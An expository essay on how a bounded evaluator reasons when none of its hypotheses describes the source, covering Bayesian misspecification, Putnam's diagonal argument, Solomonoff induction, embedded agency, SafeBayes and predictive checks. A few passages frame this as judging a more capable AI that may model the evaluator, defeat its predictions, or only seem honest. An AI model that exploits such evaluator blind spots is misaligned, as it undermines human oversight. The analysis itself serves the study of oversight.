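# How a bounded evaluator should reason about outputs beyond its hypothesis class

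## Evaluators, sources and hypothesis classes

A bounded evaluator is a person or program that must judge outputs with limited computation, limited data and a limited set of hypotheses. The source is whatever produces those outputs, such as a student whose exam a teacher marks, a consultant whose forecast a manager reads, or an AI model whose proof a mathematician must accept or reject. The source is often more capable than the evaluator, which is usually why the evaluator consults it. The evaluator wants to know how the source behaves and whether a particular output is true, but its hypotheses may all be too simple to describe the source.

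The standard theory of such reasoning is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a list of hypotheses about the source, called the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every output the source might produce. A hypothesis's prior is its share of the evaluator's belief before any outputs arrive, and its posterior is its share afterwards. To calculate the posteriors, the evaluator multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed outputs, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a hypothesis has a prior of zero or is missing from the list, no output can raise its share above zero.

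A case is realizable if the class contains the true description of the source and the prior gives that description some positive probability, however small. If the true description is absent, the class is misspecified. Misspecification can be harmless. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of an observer who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, when it strictly alternates between heads and tails. The observer's forecast settles at one half, which matches the average but misses the alternation.

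### A grader and a solver

Misspecification does more damage when the evaluator applies a conclusion about one kind of case to another. Suppose a grader believes that a solver answers each question correctly with probability either 0.6 or 0.9, independently of the other questions, and initially considers the two probabilities equally likely. The grader can check only easy questions. It checks twenty, and all the answers are correct.

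Each correct answer has probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under the other, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After ten correct answers the odds are about 58 to 1. After twenty they are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1, and the posterior probability of the 0.9 hypothesis is about 0.9997. The grader now puts the probability that the solver gets the next question right very close to 0.9, even if the question is hard, because under each hypothesis that probability is the same for easy and hard questions.

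The real solver is always right on easy questions and right half the time on hard ones. On a hundred hard questions, the grader expects about ninety correct answers, but the solver will give about fifty. The grader's arithmetic is correct, but more evidence from easy questions makes it more confident in a false hypothesis. After forty correct easy answers, the odds for that hypothesis stand at 11 million to 1. Neither hypothesis includes the difference between easy and hard questions, so no amount of data can lead the grader to it.

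Adding the missing hypothesis makes the case realizable, but the grader may still be unable to learn from easy questions how reliable the solver is on hard ones. Suppose the grader adds the true description and, with the same prior probability, the hypothesis that the solver is right about everything. Both hypotheses give probability 1 to every correct easy answer, so checking easy questions never changes their relative probability. After enough easy questions, each has a probability of nearly one half, and the grader's forecast for a hard question is 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, a number that comes entirely from the prior.

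### Four senses of "beyond"

The example mixes two problems, and there are at least two others. Someone who says an output is beyond an evaluator may mean any of these four.

The evaluator may be unable to represent the source. This is the grader with only 0.6 and 0.9 on its list.

An evaluator may also have the right hypothesis but be unable to compute what it implies. For example, a grader might have the solver's complete source code, but running it would take a century. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Bayesian updating requires each hypothesis to assign definite probabilities to the observations, so observations can't count for or against a hypothesis whose predictions nobody can work out.

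How often this matters is open to dispute. A reader's comment under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner who must identify which of two functions is labelling networks with numbers. One function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are generally infeasible to compute on large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network of n points that are all connected to each other, which the first function labels n and the second labels 1. So an evaluator can sometimes identify a source that it cannot feasibly simulate. The person who replied agreed but called such cases contrived, because it is very hard to imagine a class that is broad enough to be useful, is feasible to learn and contains an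 exact description of the real world. That seems right about exact descriptions of the world, but the example still matters for evaluators, because they often need only to tell a few candidate sources apart and may be free to choose the test.

An evaluator who cannot check a source's answers may know a lot about the source without knowing which answers are true. For example, a grader may know for certain that a solver gets half the hard questions right but not know which half. An evaluator can also check an answer without understanding its source. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number, even without knowing how they were found.

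Finally, the evaluator may fail to perceive a relevant difference between two outputs. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that the evaluator's verdict then cannot depend on that difference.

### Why a bigger class does not remove the problem

Each hypothesis added to an evaluator's class repairs one failure. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general argument that no procedure anyone could run will ever repair them all. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the argument, which needs only a source that emits a string of 0s and 1s and a predictor that states a probability for each next symbol.

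Putnam asked two things of a universal predictor. It should eventually catch on to every pattern that a computer program could generate, so that its probability for the correct next symbol rises above one half and stays there. And it should itself be something a computer program can carry out. No predictor meets both conditions, because anyone who has a computable predictor can build a string that defeats it:

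1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first symbol is 1.
2. If the probability is above 0.5, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Show the predictor the string so far, ask about the next symbol, and apply the same rule.
4. Continue without end.

These steps are a program, so the string is a computable pattern. Yet the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above one half. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, expresses this error as log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is at least one bit per symbol, so at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 symbols, while a forecaster who knew the rule would have a loss of zero.

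For a Bayesian evaluator, the predictor is the hypothesis class together with the prior. If the string's rule were in the class with prior probability w, the evaluator's total loss on the string would be at most −log₂ w bits. The loss grows without bound, so the rule is not in the class. Every evaluator that can compute its own predictions therefore has at least one computable source outside its class, and enlarging the class only changes which source that is.

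Putnam's example of a pattern was the law that the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists could establish such a law if it held, so an adequate account of their methods must allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law like that, and he was willing to restrict attention to laws "of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Carnap's position is reasonable for many natural processes, but much less so when the source is another reasoner, which may be able to compute primes or may have studied the evaluator's rule.

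Putnam thought that working scientists avoid this problem. They accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and this leads them to any true computable hypothesis, provided that someone proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that scientists are in the same predicament as Bayesians, because their success depends on that proviso. The rule for accepting hypotheses is only a framework until something supplies the hypotheses, and no specific method of any kind can meet both of Putnam's conditions.

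Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that the defeating string is hardly more complex than the predictor it defeats. The complexity of a string or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The defeating string needs only the predictor's own program and a short, fixed piece of code that flips each prediction. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have complexity of about n or more. Legg also constructs such a predictor with complexity only slightly above n, so raising n by one bit requires roughly one more bit of predictor.

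A simple evaluator can still learn some complex sources. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will learn a sequence of a million random symbols followed by 0s forever. Success depends on whether the evaluator's class contains a hypothesis that eventually matches the source. The relative complexity of the evaluator and the source settles this only for guarantees that cover every source up to a given complexity.

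Legg allows predictors unlimited time, which lets one short program learn every sequence whose n-th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. That covers practically any source that anyone could build. But at the n-th symbol the program runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ steps at the fortieth symbol. No real evaluator can do this. The flipping argument also works for any measure of complexity on which reversing one bit adds little complexity, including measures that count time or memory. A source with a little more computing time than the evaluator can run the evaluator's own predictor and output the opposite of each prediction.

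### Solomonoff's universal class

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose hypothesis class contains every computable source. In the simplest version, which Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter describes, one lists all the computable probability distributions over sequences, gives each a positive weight, and predicts with the weighted average. If the data come from any distribution on the list, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Whether or not they do, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any listed distribution by at most a constant, the negative logarithm of that distribution's weight. In its essay, MIRI uses this bound to argue that a user of the mixture need only assume that rival predictors are computable, not that the world is.

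The mixture is not computable. It meets Putnam's first condition, so by his argument it must fail the second. The mathematician Leonid Levin later developed a version whose underlying values a program can approach steadily from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the ratio lacks this property. A program can still approach the right prediction in the limit, but its next approximation may be worse than its last, and it never indicates when it is close.

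An evaluator with a deadline must stop the approximation somewhere. If the stopping rule is computable, the result is another computable predictor, with its own defeating string. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, also concludes that no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour of the original. Sterkenburg adds that "approximate Solomonoff" is nearly empty as advice, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and cut-off. The objection therefore fails for any evaluator that has to run, because such an evaluator always has restrictive assumptions. It does better to ask what they are and where they hold.

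### An evaluator inside the world it judges

So far we have assumed that the evaluator is separate from the source. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who has this kind of separation, with Emmy, who does not. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than that world and cannot store even one fully accurate and detailed hypothesis about it. Solomonoff-style agents resemble Alexei because they are uncomputable but reason about computable environments. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an embedded agent, like Emmy, as a small machine running within a universal computer, and find that it remains constrained whatever its capacity.

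The evaluator's problem is harder when the source also models the evaluator. Suppose a powerful predictor, Omega, has a perfect model of Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, that model would contain a perfect model of Bob, so Bob would have to fit inside a part of himself. MIRI's essay gives a more everyday example, in which someone must map the final route of a road still under construction. However skilled the mapmaker, the map can't be accurate, because the builders will read it and deliberately build a different route.

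Game theorists call this difficulty the grain of truth problem. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has such a prior and plays a best response to its beliefs, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

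A small hypothesis class can contain the best response to any prior over it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it. The player then has to be cleverer than any opponent it considers possible, and when both players are in that position, each one's strategy may be missing from the other's class.

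Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no program could. A reflective oracle takes a randomised program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above or below p. The program may query the same oracle, so one can attempt Putnam's trick by writing a program that queries which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For this program, it gives each answer with probability one half, so the program outputs 1 with probability one half and neither output is more likely.

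If all players share such an oracle, some class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. The 2016 paper proved that players converge to near-equilibrium if they sample a hypothesis from their beliefs and act on it for a while. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that this did not fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned straightforward Bayesian players, and supplies the proof for those players. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to agents that predict their own actions as part of the world, with a class that includes all computable universes.

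These results show that reasoners who model one another can sometimes include each other in their hypothesis classes, but they give a bounded evaluator very little to use. A program can approach some reflective oracles in the limit, but no reflective oracle is computable, so an evaluator with a deadline has the same problem it had with Solomonoff's mixture. The players must also all consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify outside special cases, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

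## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

An evaluator whose hypotheses are all false can still apply Bayes' rule and get posteriors that add up to 1. If the priors were roughly equal, a posterior of 0.99 means that the hypothesis has predicted the outputs much better than its rivals, not that it is probably true.

### Convergence on the closest hypothesis

Suppose the source draws each output independently from a distribution P, while a hypothesis describes the outputs as draws from another distribution, Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from P to Q is

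D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over every output y that the source can produce. This is the average extra log loss per output of a forecaster who uses Q instead of P. It is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. If Q gives probability zero to something the source sometimes produces, the divergence is infinite, and the first such output eliminates the hypothesis for good.

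The posterior tends to concentrate on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. Suppose we compare two hypotheses, Q₁ and Q₂. Each output y multiplies the odds in favour of Q₁ by Q₁(y)/Q₂(y), so it adds ln(Q₁(y)/Q₂(y)) to the log odds. By the law of large numbers, the average amount added per output converges to its expected value under P, which is D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁). If Q₁ is closer than Q₂ by 0.1, a hundred outputs add about 10 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. In a finite class, the posterior of every hypothesis further away than the closest one falls in this way until it is near zero. Only the difference between the divergences matters, so the same is true when both are enormous.

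Berk (1966) gave a general version of this result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which may contain more than one hypothesis. Berk also gave an example in which the posterior does not converge within that set.

Infinite classes need extra conditions, because among infinitely many poor hypotheses some may fit the data by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, assume independent outputs from a fixed distribution and a closest hypothesis at finite divergence. Their two main conditions are that the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and that the class is simple enough for statistical tests to separate the poor hypotheses from the closest one. Under these conditions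 the posterior concentrates around the closest hypothesis, more slowly when the class is more complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that the condition on the prior is not enough by itself.

The closest hypothesis can be useful. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's applications, a statistician fits a curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. The posterior still converges to the right curve, so the mistake does little harm if the statistician only needs the curve.

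### What "closest" leaves open

KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the outputs the evaluator receives, so selecting different outputs can change which hypothesis is closest. For the grader with only 0.6 and 0.9 on its list, the same solver is closest to 0.9 if more than about 55% of the checked questions are easy, and to 0.6 if fewer are.

Two hypotheses may also predict the data equally well but differ on what the evaluator wants to know. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) describes a worker with a stalled career who wonders whether to blame her ability or her circumstances. In the model, ability q and circumstances c are numbers between 0 and 1. Two measures of her success have averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant between 0 and 1. Both averages are zero. This would be true if she had no ability, whatever her circumstances.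 It would also be true if q and c both equalled d, so that her circumstances exactly cancelled her ability. The two explanations give identical predictions, so no further data on these measures can separate them.

Jin proves that the worker becomes almost certain that she lacks ability, even if the other explanation is true. After n observations, most of the posterior lies on values of q and c whose divergence is within about 1/n of the minimum. Around the lack-of-ability explanation, these values form a strip along the whole range of circumstances, with a width proportional to 1/√n. Around the other explanation, both q and c must be nearly right, so the values form a small patch with an area proportional to 1/n. The odds in favour of the strip therefore grow roughly as √n.

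Jin's worker has the truth in her hypothesis class, so misspecification isn't the cause here. But the theorem also covers misspecified classes, and Jin shows that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation the posterior concentrates on. An evaluator trying to tell whether a source is honest or has merely had no reason to lie so far may be in the worker's position. If so, near-certainty in the posterior would reflect how many ways each explanation can fit the data, which may have nothing to do with whether the source is honest.

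### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth and make different predictions, the posterior can swing between them forever. Suppose a coin is fair, but an evaluator believes it lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4 and gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. Both hypotheses have the same divergence from the truth, ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.14.

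A head has probability 3/4 under one hypothesis and 1/4 under the other, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three. The log odds are therefore (heads minus tails) × ln 3. If 100 flips give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis. A fair coin gives odds at least this extreme, in either direction, in about 37% of runs of 100 flips.

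If the next hundred flips include 45 heads, the odds return to even. The difference between heads and tails is a random walk: it moves up or down by one with each flip and, with probability 1, returns to zero infinitely often. The evaluator therefore keeps changing its mind forever. Its confidence between reversals still grows, because the typical difference grows as the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, a typical difference is about 100, which corresponds to odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1.

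A slight bias in the coin would eventually stop the reversals. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the hypothesis 3/4 would be slightly closer to the truth, and the difference between heads and tails would drift upwards by 0.02 per flip on average. The drift would match the typical random fluctuation only after about 2,500 flips. From then on the evaluator would increasingly settle on 3/4, which is still badly wrong. Jewson (2026) makes the general point in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not reduce the effect of a misspecified class.

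The evaluator could notice that heads come up about half the time, which neither hypothesis predicts. That requires a test of fit, and Bayes' rule does not include one, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

### Credible sets with the wrong width

Evaluators often report a range instead of a single hypothesis. A 95% credible set is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the right value in 95% of repeated samples. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the two sets are nearly the same in large samples if the hypothesis class contains the truth. This result, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, is the usual reason for treating a Bayesian's stated uncertainty as a reliable error rate.

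When every hypothesis is false, the posterior's width can misstate the sampling error. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred at the best estimate of the closest hypothesis. But its width depends on how sharply the model's fit worsens away from that hypothesis. The estimate's sampling error also depends on how much the data actually vary, so the two can differ by any factor.

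Their example is a model that gets the variance wrong. Suppose an evaluator wants to know a source's average error and assumes that individual errors are normal with standard deviation 1. After n errors, the 95% credible set extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample average. If the real standard deviation is 5, the set should be five times as wide, and it contains the true average only about 30% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the set is twice as wide as it needs to be and almost always contains the true average. More data improves the evaluator's estimate of the average, but the width of the credible set stays wrong by the same factor because the set and the real sampling error shrink at the same rate.

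### When updating misses a good approximation

In the cases so far, the posterior has concentrated on the hypotheses closest to the truth. In finite samples it can also concentrate on much worse ones, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated each data point by tossing a coin. On heads, the input x was a random number between −1 and 1, and the output y was zero plus random noise. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed that the noise had the same variance at every x.

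That assumption is false, because half the points have no noise at all. But the class contains an excellent approximation, a flat line at zero with the correct average variance. This hypothesis is the closest in KL divergence and gives the smallest squared errors. It also belongs to the simplest group of hypotheses, which the prior gives substantial weight. Even so, after 100 data points the posterior average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, which lie exactly on the right line, ordinary updating worked very well.

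In the coin example, an equal mixture of the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 predicts heads with probability one half, which is better than either hypothesis alone. In the regression, a mixture of bad curves can likewise predict better than the best single curve. Curves that pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere produce a combined forecast that is precise at x = 0 and vague elsewhere. This forecast resembles the real data more closely than any hypothesis with constant noise. Bayesian updating rewards low log loss, which the bad hypotheses achieve together here.

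Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run of a related experiment with 50 input variables, the mixture's total log loss after about 90 points was more than 30 units lower than that of the best single hypothesis. Under the statistician's prior and hypotheses, the chance of such a lead is below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The mixture still had large squared errors, because low log loss implies small squared errors only for individual hypotheses in this class, and the mixture is not one of them.

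With enough data, ordinary updating recovered in these experiments, but it took much longer when the class included models with up to 100 variables than when the limit was 50. The limit made no difference when the class contained the truth. So adding hypotheses to a misspecified class can make the posterior worse. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but do not prove, that the posterior would never recover if there were no limit. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which require stronger conditions when the class is misspecified than when it contains the truth.

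They describe their data as "evilly chosen", but the effect only shrinks, and does not disappear, when the easy points lie elsewhere and have a little noise. An evaluator's data also often mix easy cases with difficult ones.

### Tempered posteriors

The standard fix is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1, before multiplying by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the evaluator never learns. In the coin example, η = 0.4 reduces the odds from 3¹⁰ to 3⁴, or 81 to 1. But a constant power only rescales the random walk, so the odds still reverse and eventually become extreme.

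For ordinary models with few parameters, tempering changes the width of the posterior but not its centre. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* that, in large samples, the posterior looks as it would with η × n observations instead of n. In the example with the wrong variance, η = 1/25 repairs the credible set by making it five times as wide, so that it contains the true average 95% of the time. But the case with standard deviation 0.5 needs η = 4, so no single power works for an evaluator who estimates both quantities in one model. Jewson confirms that in general one power cannot correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

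In the regression example, tempering also moves the posterior to a better place. If η is small enough, Grünwald and van Ommen show, tempered updating is mathematically the same as ordinary updating on an altered class that does contain the truth, so the usual convergence results apply. The right η depends on the unknown source, and they choose it with a procedure called SafeBayes:

1. Pick a list of candidate values for η. Theirs had 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
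2. For each candidate, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior before each new point.
3. Score that posterior by the log loss to expect from a single hypothesis drawn at random from it.
4. Choose the η with the lowest total score.

The third step prevents hypercompression. A posterior full of bad curves may have low log loss as a mixture, but a single curve drawn from it will usually predict badly. When the researchers chose η by the mixture's loss, which is the natural Bayesian method, η stayed too close to 1 and the failure remained.

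SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 for the polynomial curves and predicted very well. Across the experiments, it did far better than ordinary updating when the class was misspecified and only slightly worse when the class was well specified. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the approach to a wider family of models and reports substantial improvements on some real data. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also find that departures from Bayes' rule can benefit a lone learner in Berk's setting.

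The main drawback of a smaller η is slower learning. The guaranteed rate of convergence falls in proportion to η, so an evaluator using η = 0.4 may need about two and a half times as much data as one using η = 1. SafeBayes must also compute a posterior for every candidate η at every data point, and the η it selects can depend on the order of the data, even when that order carries no information. Its correctness proofs hold only under fairly restrictive conditions.

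Even a perfect choice of η leads only to the hypothesis closest in KL divergence. Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material gives the example of someone who wants to minimise absolute error, for which the best single forecast is the median. The standard regression model leads to the mean, which can be far from the median. The evaluator can replace the log loss in the update with absolute error, but then has to know in advance which question matters. Unrelated questions may need different updates.

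### What survives: a bound on total loss

Following Bayes' rule provides little assurance by itself. Molavi (2025) proves in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that if the model may be wrong, Bayes' rule puts almost no restriction on how beliefs change, at least when the possibilities are finite or bounded and the prior excludes none of them. But the log-loss bound for Solomonoff's mixture holds for every Bayesian evaluator, with no assumption about the source, because it follows from the update rule alone.

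Write wᵢ for the prior of hypothesis i, and hᵢ(x) for the probability that it gives to the whole observed sequence x. The evaluator's forecast at each step is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current posteriors. Multiplying these forecasts together gives the probability that the evaluator assigned to the whole sequence at the start:

M(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢhᵢ(x).

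The inequality holds because every term in the sum is at least zero. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln hᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ).

The left-hand side is the evaluator's total log loss, and −ln hᵢ(x) is the total log loss of hypothesis i. So the evaluator's loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most ln(1/wᵢ), however long the sequence. With N equally likely hypotheses, the excess is at most ln N. In the lecture notes *COS 511*, Schapire and Wan (2019) stress that this holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. They also cover sources whose behaviour changes. An evaluator can match the total log loss of the best sequence of hypotheses that switches k times during T outputs, apart from an extra loss of about ln N + ln T for each switch.

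In the coin example, the excess is at most ln 2, or 0.69. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the hypothesis 3/4 has a total loss of about 78.2 and the evaluator about 78.9. Forecasting one half every time would give a loss of only 69.3. The bound compares the evaluator only with its own hypotheses, so if they all predict badly, the evaluator may too. Against a string built by Putnam's method, the evaluator can satisfy the bound and still do worse on every symbol than a constant forecast of one half.

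The bound also covers only log loss. MIRI warns that without realizability, an evaluator's probabilities may be badly calibrated, so events it calls 75% likely may happen much more or less often than that. It may also estimate averages and hidden quantities poorly and get causes wrong.

### Good predictions and bad actions

An evaluator usually forecasts to make decisions, and low loss relative to the class does not guarantee good ones. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the coin evaluator puts the probability of another head at almost exactly 3/4. It therefore accepts a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails, expecting to gain 25 cents each time. With a fair coin, it loses 50 cents each time on average. Someone who had believed the 3/4 hypothesis from the start would accept the same bet, so the evaluator does no worse than that hypothesis. An evaluator that judged each act by its worst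 expected result under the two hypotheses would decline.

The same gap appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealized agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The loss bound covers AIXI's predictions, but, as MIRI points out, all known proofs that AIXI or its variants act well also assume realizability.

A further problem arises when the evaluator's actions determine which data it sees. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling, a common method for choosing actions. The learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the best action under that hypothesis, and updates on the result. They classify every possible long-run outcome for the case of two actions and two hypotheses.

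Suppose an evaluator must choose one of two advisers each day. The first adviser's advice is worth 1 on average and the second's is worth 2, with some random variation. One hypothesis puts their average values at 1 and 0, and the other puts them at 0 and 2. Each hypothesis is exactly right about the adviser it rates higher, so consulting that adviser produces evidence in its favour. Chance early results determine which hypothesis the posterior settles on. If it settles on the first hypothesis, the evaluator consults the worse adviser almost every day from then on. It predicts what it sees nearly perfectly, but gets an average of 1 less a day than it would from the better adviser.

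Now suppose the advisers are worth 1 and 1.5. One hypothesis puts them at 3 and 1.5, and the other at 1 and 3, so each overestimates the adviser it rates higher and is right about the other. Consulting the adviser that a hypothesis rates higher therefore produces evidence against that hypothesis. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior never settles in cases like this. The evaluator keeps switching between the two advisers, and its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of days.

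## Detecting that no hypothesis fits, and what detection misses

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to find the best of its hypotheses, but not to check whether any of them is adequate. For that, it has to compare the outputs with what the hypotheses predicted. Suppose an evaluator assumes that a coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. After 55 heads in 100 flips, it is almost certain of 3/4. But a coin with that bias gives 55 heads or fewer in only about one run in 90,000, and the other hypothesis fits even worse. Lack of fit means that the outputs are improbable under every hypothesis in the class, as they are here.

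### Predictive checks

The statistician George Box thought that scientists alternate between two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, splits a model into a part for each. For a hypothesis h and data y,

P(y, h) = P(h | y) × P(y).

The evaluator uses the posterior, P(h | y), for estimation and P(y) to criticize the hypothesis class as a whole. P(y) is the average probability that the hypotheses assign to the data, weighted by the prior. Bayes' rule uses P(y) only to make the posteriors add up to 1, so the posteriors can be the same whether P(y) is a tenth or a trillionth.

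A small P(y) is not alarming in itself, because any particular sequence of 100 flips is improbable. The evaluator needs to know whether the data are unusual compared with what its hypotheses normally produce. A prior predictive check answers this by simulation:

1. Choose a test statistic, which is a number that summarises a data set.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior and simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
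3. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the proportion of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as unusual as the real one.

For the coin, the statistic could be the distance between the number of heads and 50. This distance is 5 in the real data, but it averages about 25 under either hypothesis, and only about one simulation in 90,000 gives 5 or less.

An evaluator can also simulate data before any outputs arrive. *Principled Bayesian Workflow*, a guide to building statistical models, does this with prior predictive checks, in which the analyst compares a model's consequences with expert knowledge and revises the model if they conflict.

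A prior predictive check tests the prior together with the hypotheses, so a vague prior can make it useless. Suppose the evaluator considers every coin bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each possible number of heads in 100 flips then has probability 1/101, so no count is surprising. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box explore what vague prior information means for the division between estimation and criticism.

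A posterior predictive check follows the same steps but draws the hypotheses from the posterior. It tests whether the hypotheses that the data favour could plausibly have produced those data. The check tends to be lenient because it uses the same data to select the hypotheses and to test them.

Whether a check detects a misfit depends on the statistic it uses. Suppose the evaluator with the vague prior sees a coin that alternates between heads and tails. After 100 flips, it has landed heads 50 times, and the posterior is concentrated around a bias of one half. The simulated data sets also have about 50 heads, so a check on the number of heads finds nothing wrong. But the real data switch between heads and tails 99 times. A fair coin averages 49.5 switches, and its probability of 99 is below one in 10²⁹. In remarks reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* (Mayo, 2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman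 makes the same point about features of the data that a model fits almost automatically. The evaluator can learn nothing about the rest of the model from agreement on those features.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that these checks should be central to Bayesian practice. They criticise the common view that science learns by updating the probabilities of competing models, because it leads researchers to choose between models without testing any of them against the data. Some theorists, they add, even advise against such tests because their theory has no room for them. Gelman and Shalizi instead recommend building a model, taking it as far as possible, and using posterior predictive checks to find out how it fails. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), this approach owes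 much to Karl Popper's view that scientific claims should face repeated and severe tests.

### Does rejection need an alternative?

Some Bayesians object that a check cannot reject a hypothesis on its own, because improbable data count against a hypothesis only if another hypothesis makes them more probable. Every sequence of 100 flips has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under a fair coin, but nobody treats every sequence as evidence against fairness. They argue that the number of switches seems a sensible statistic only because the evaluator already has alternation in mind, so the evaluator should add alternation to the class and apply Bayes' rule as usual.

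In *Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) thinks that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation and can help compare models. But its conclusions are conditional on the models under consideration, so it cannot handle what he calls the most essential part of criticism. For that he uses sampling theory to calculate how often such data would arise if the model were true.

The objection is right that choosing a statistic expresses a suspicion about what might be wrong. But a suspicion requires much less than a hypothesis, which must give a probability to every sequence. Someone who cannot do that may still suspect that each flip depends on the last, and a check can test that suspicion immediately. The objection is also right that a failed check does not show what to believe instead. It gives the evaluator a reason to stop relying on the posterior and look for new hypotheses. The evaluator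 would need a catch-all hypothesis to assign a probability to none of its hypotheses being true.

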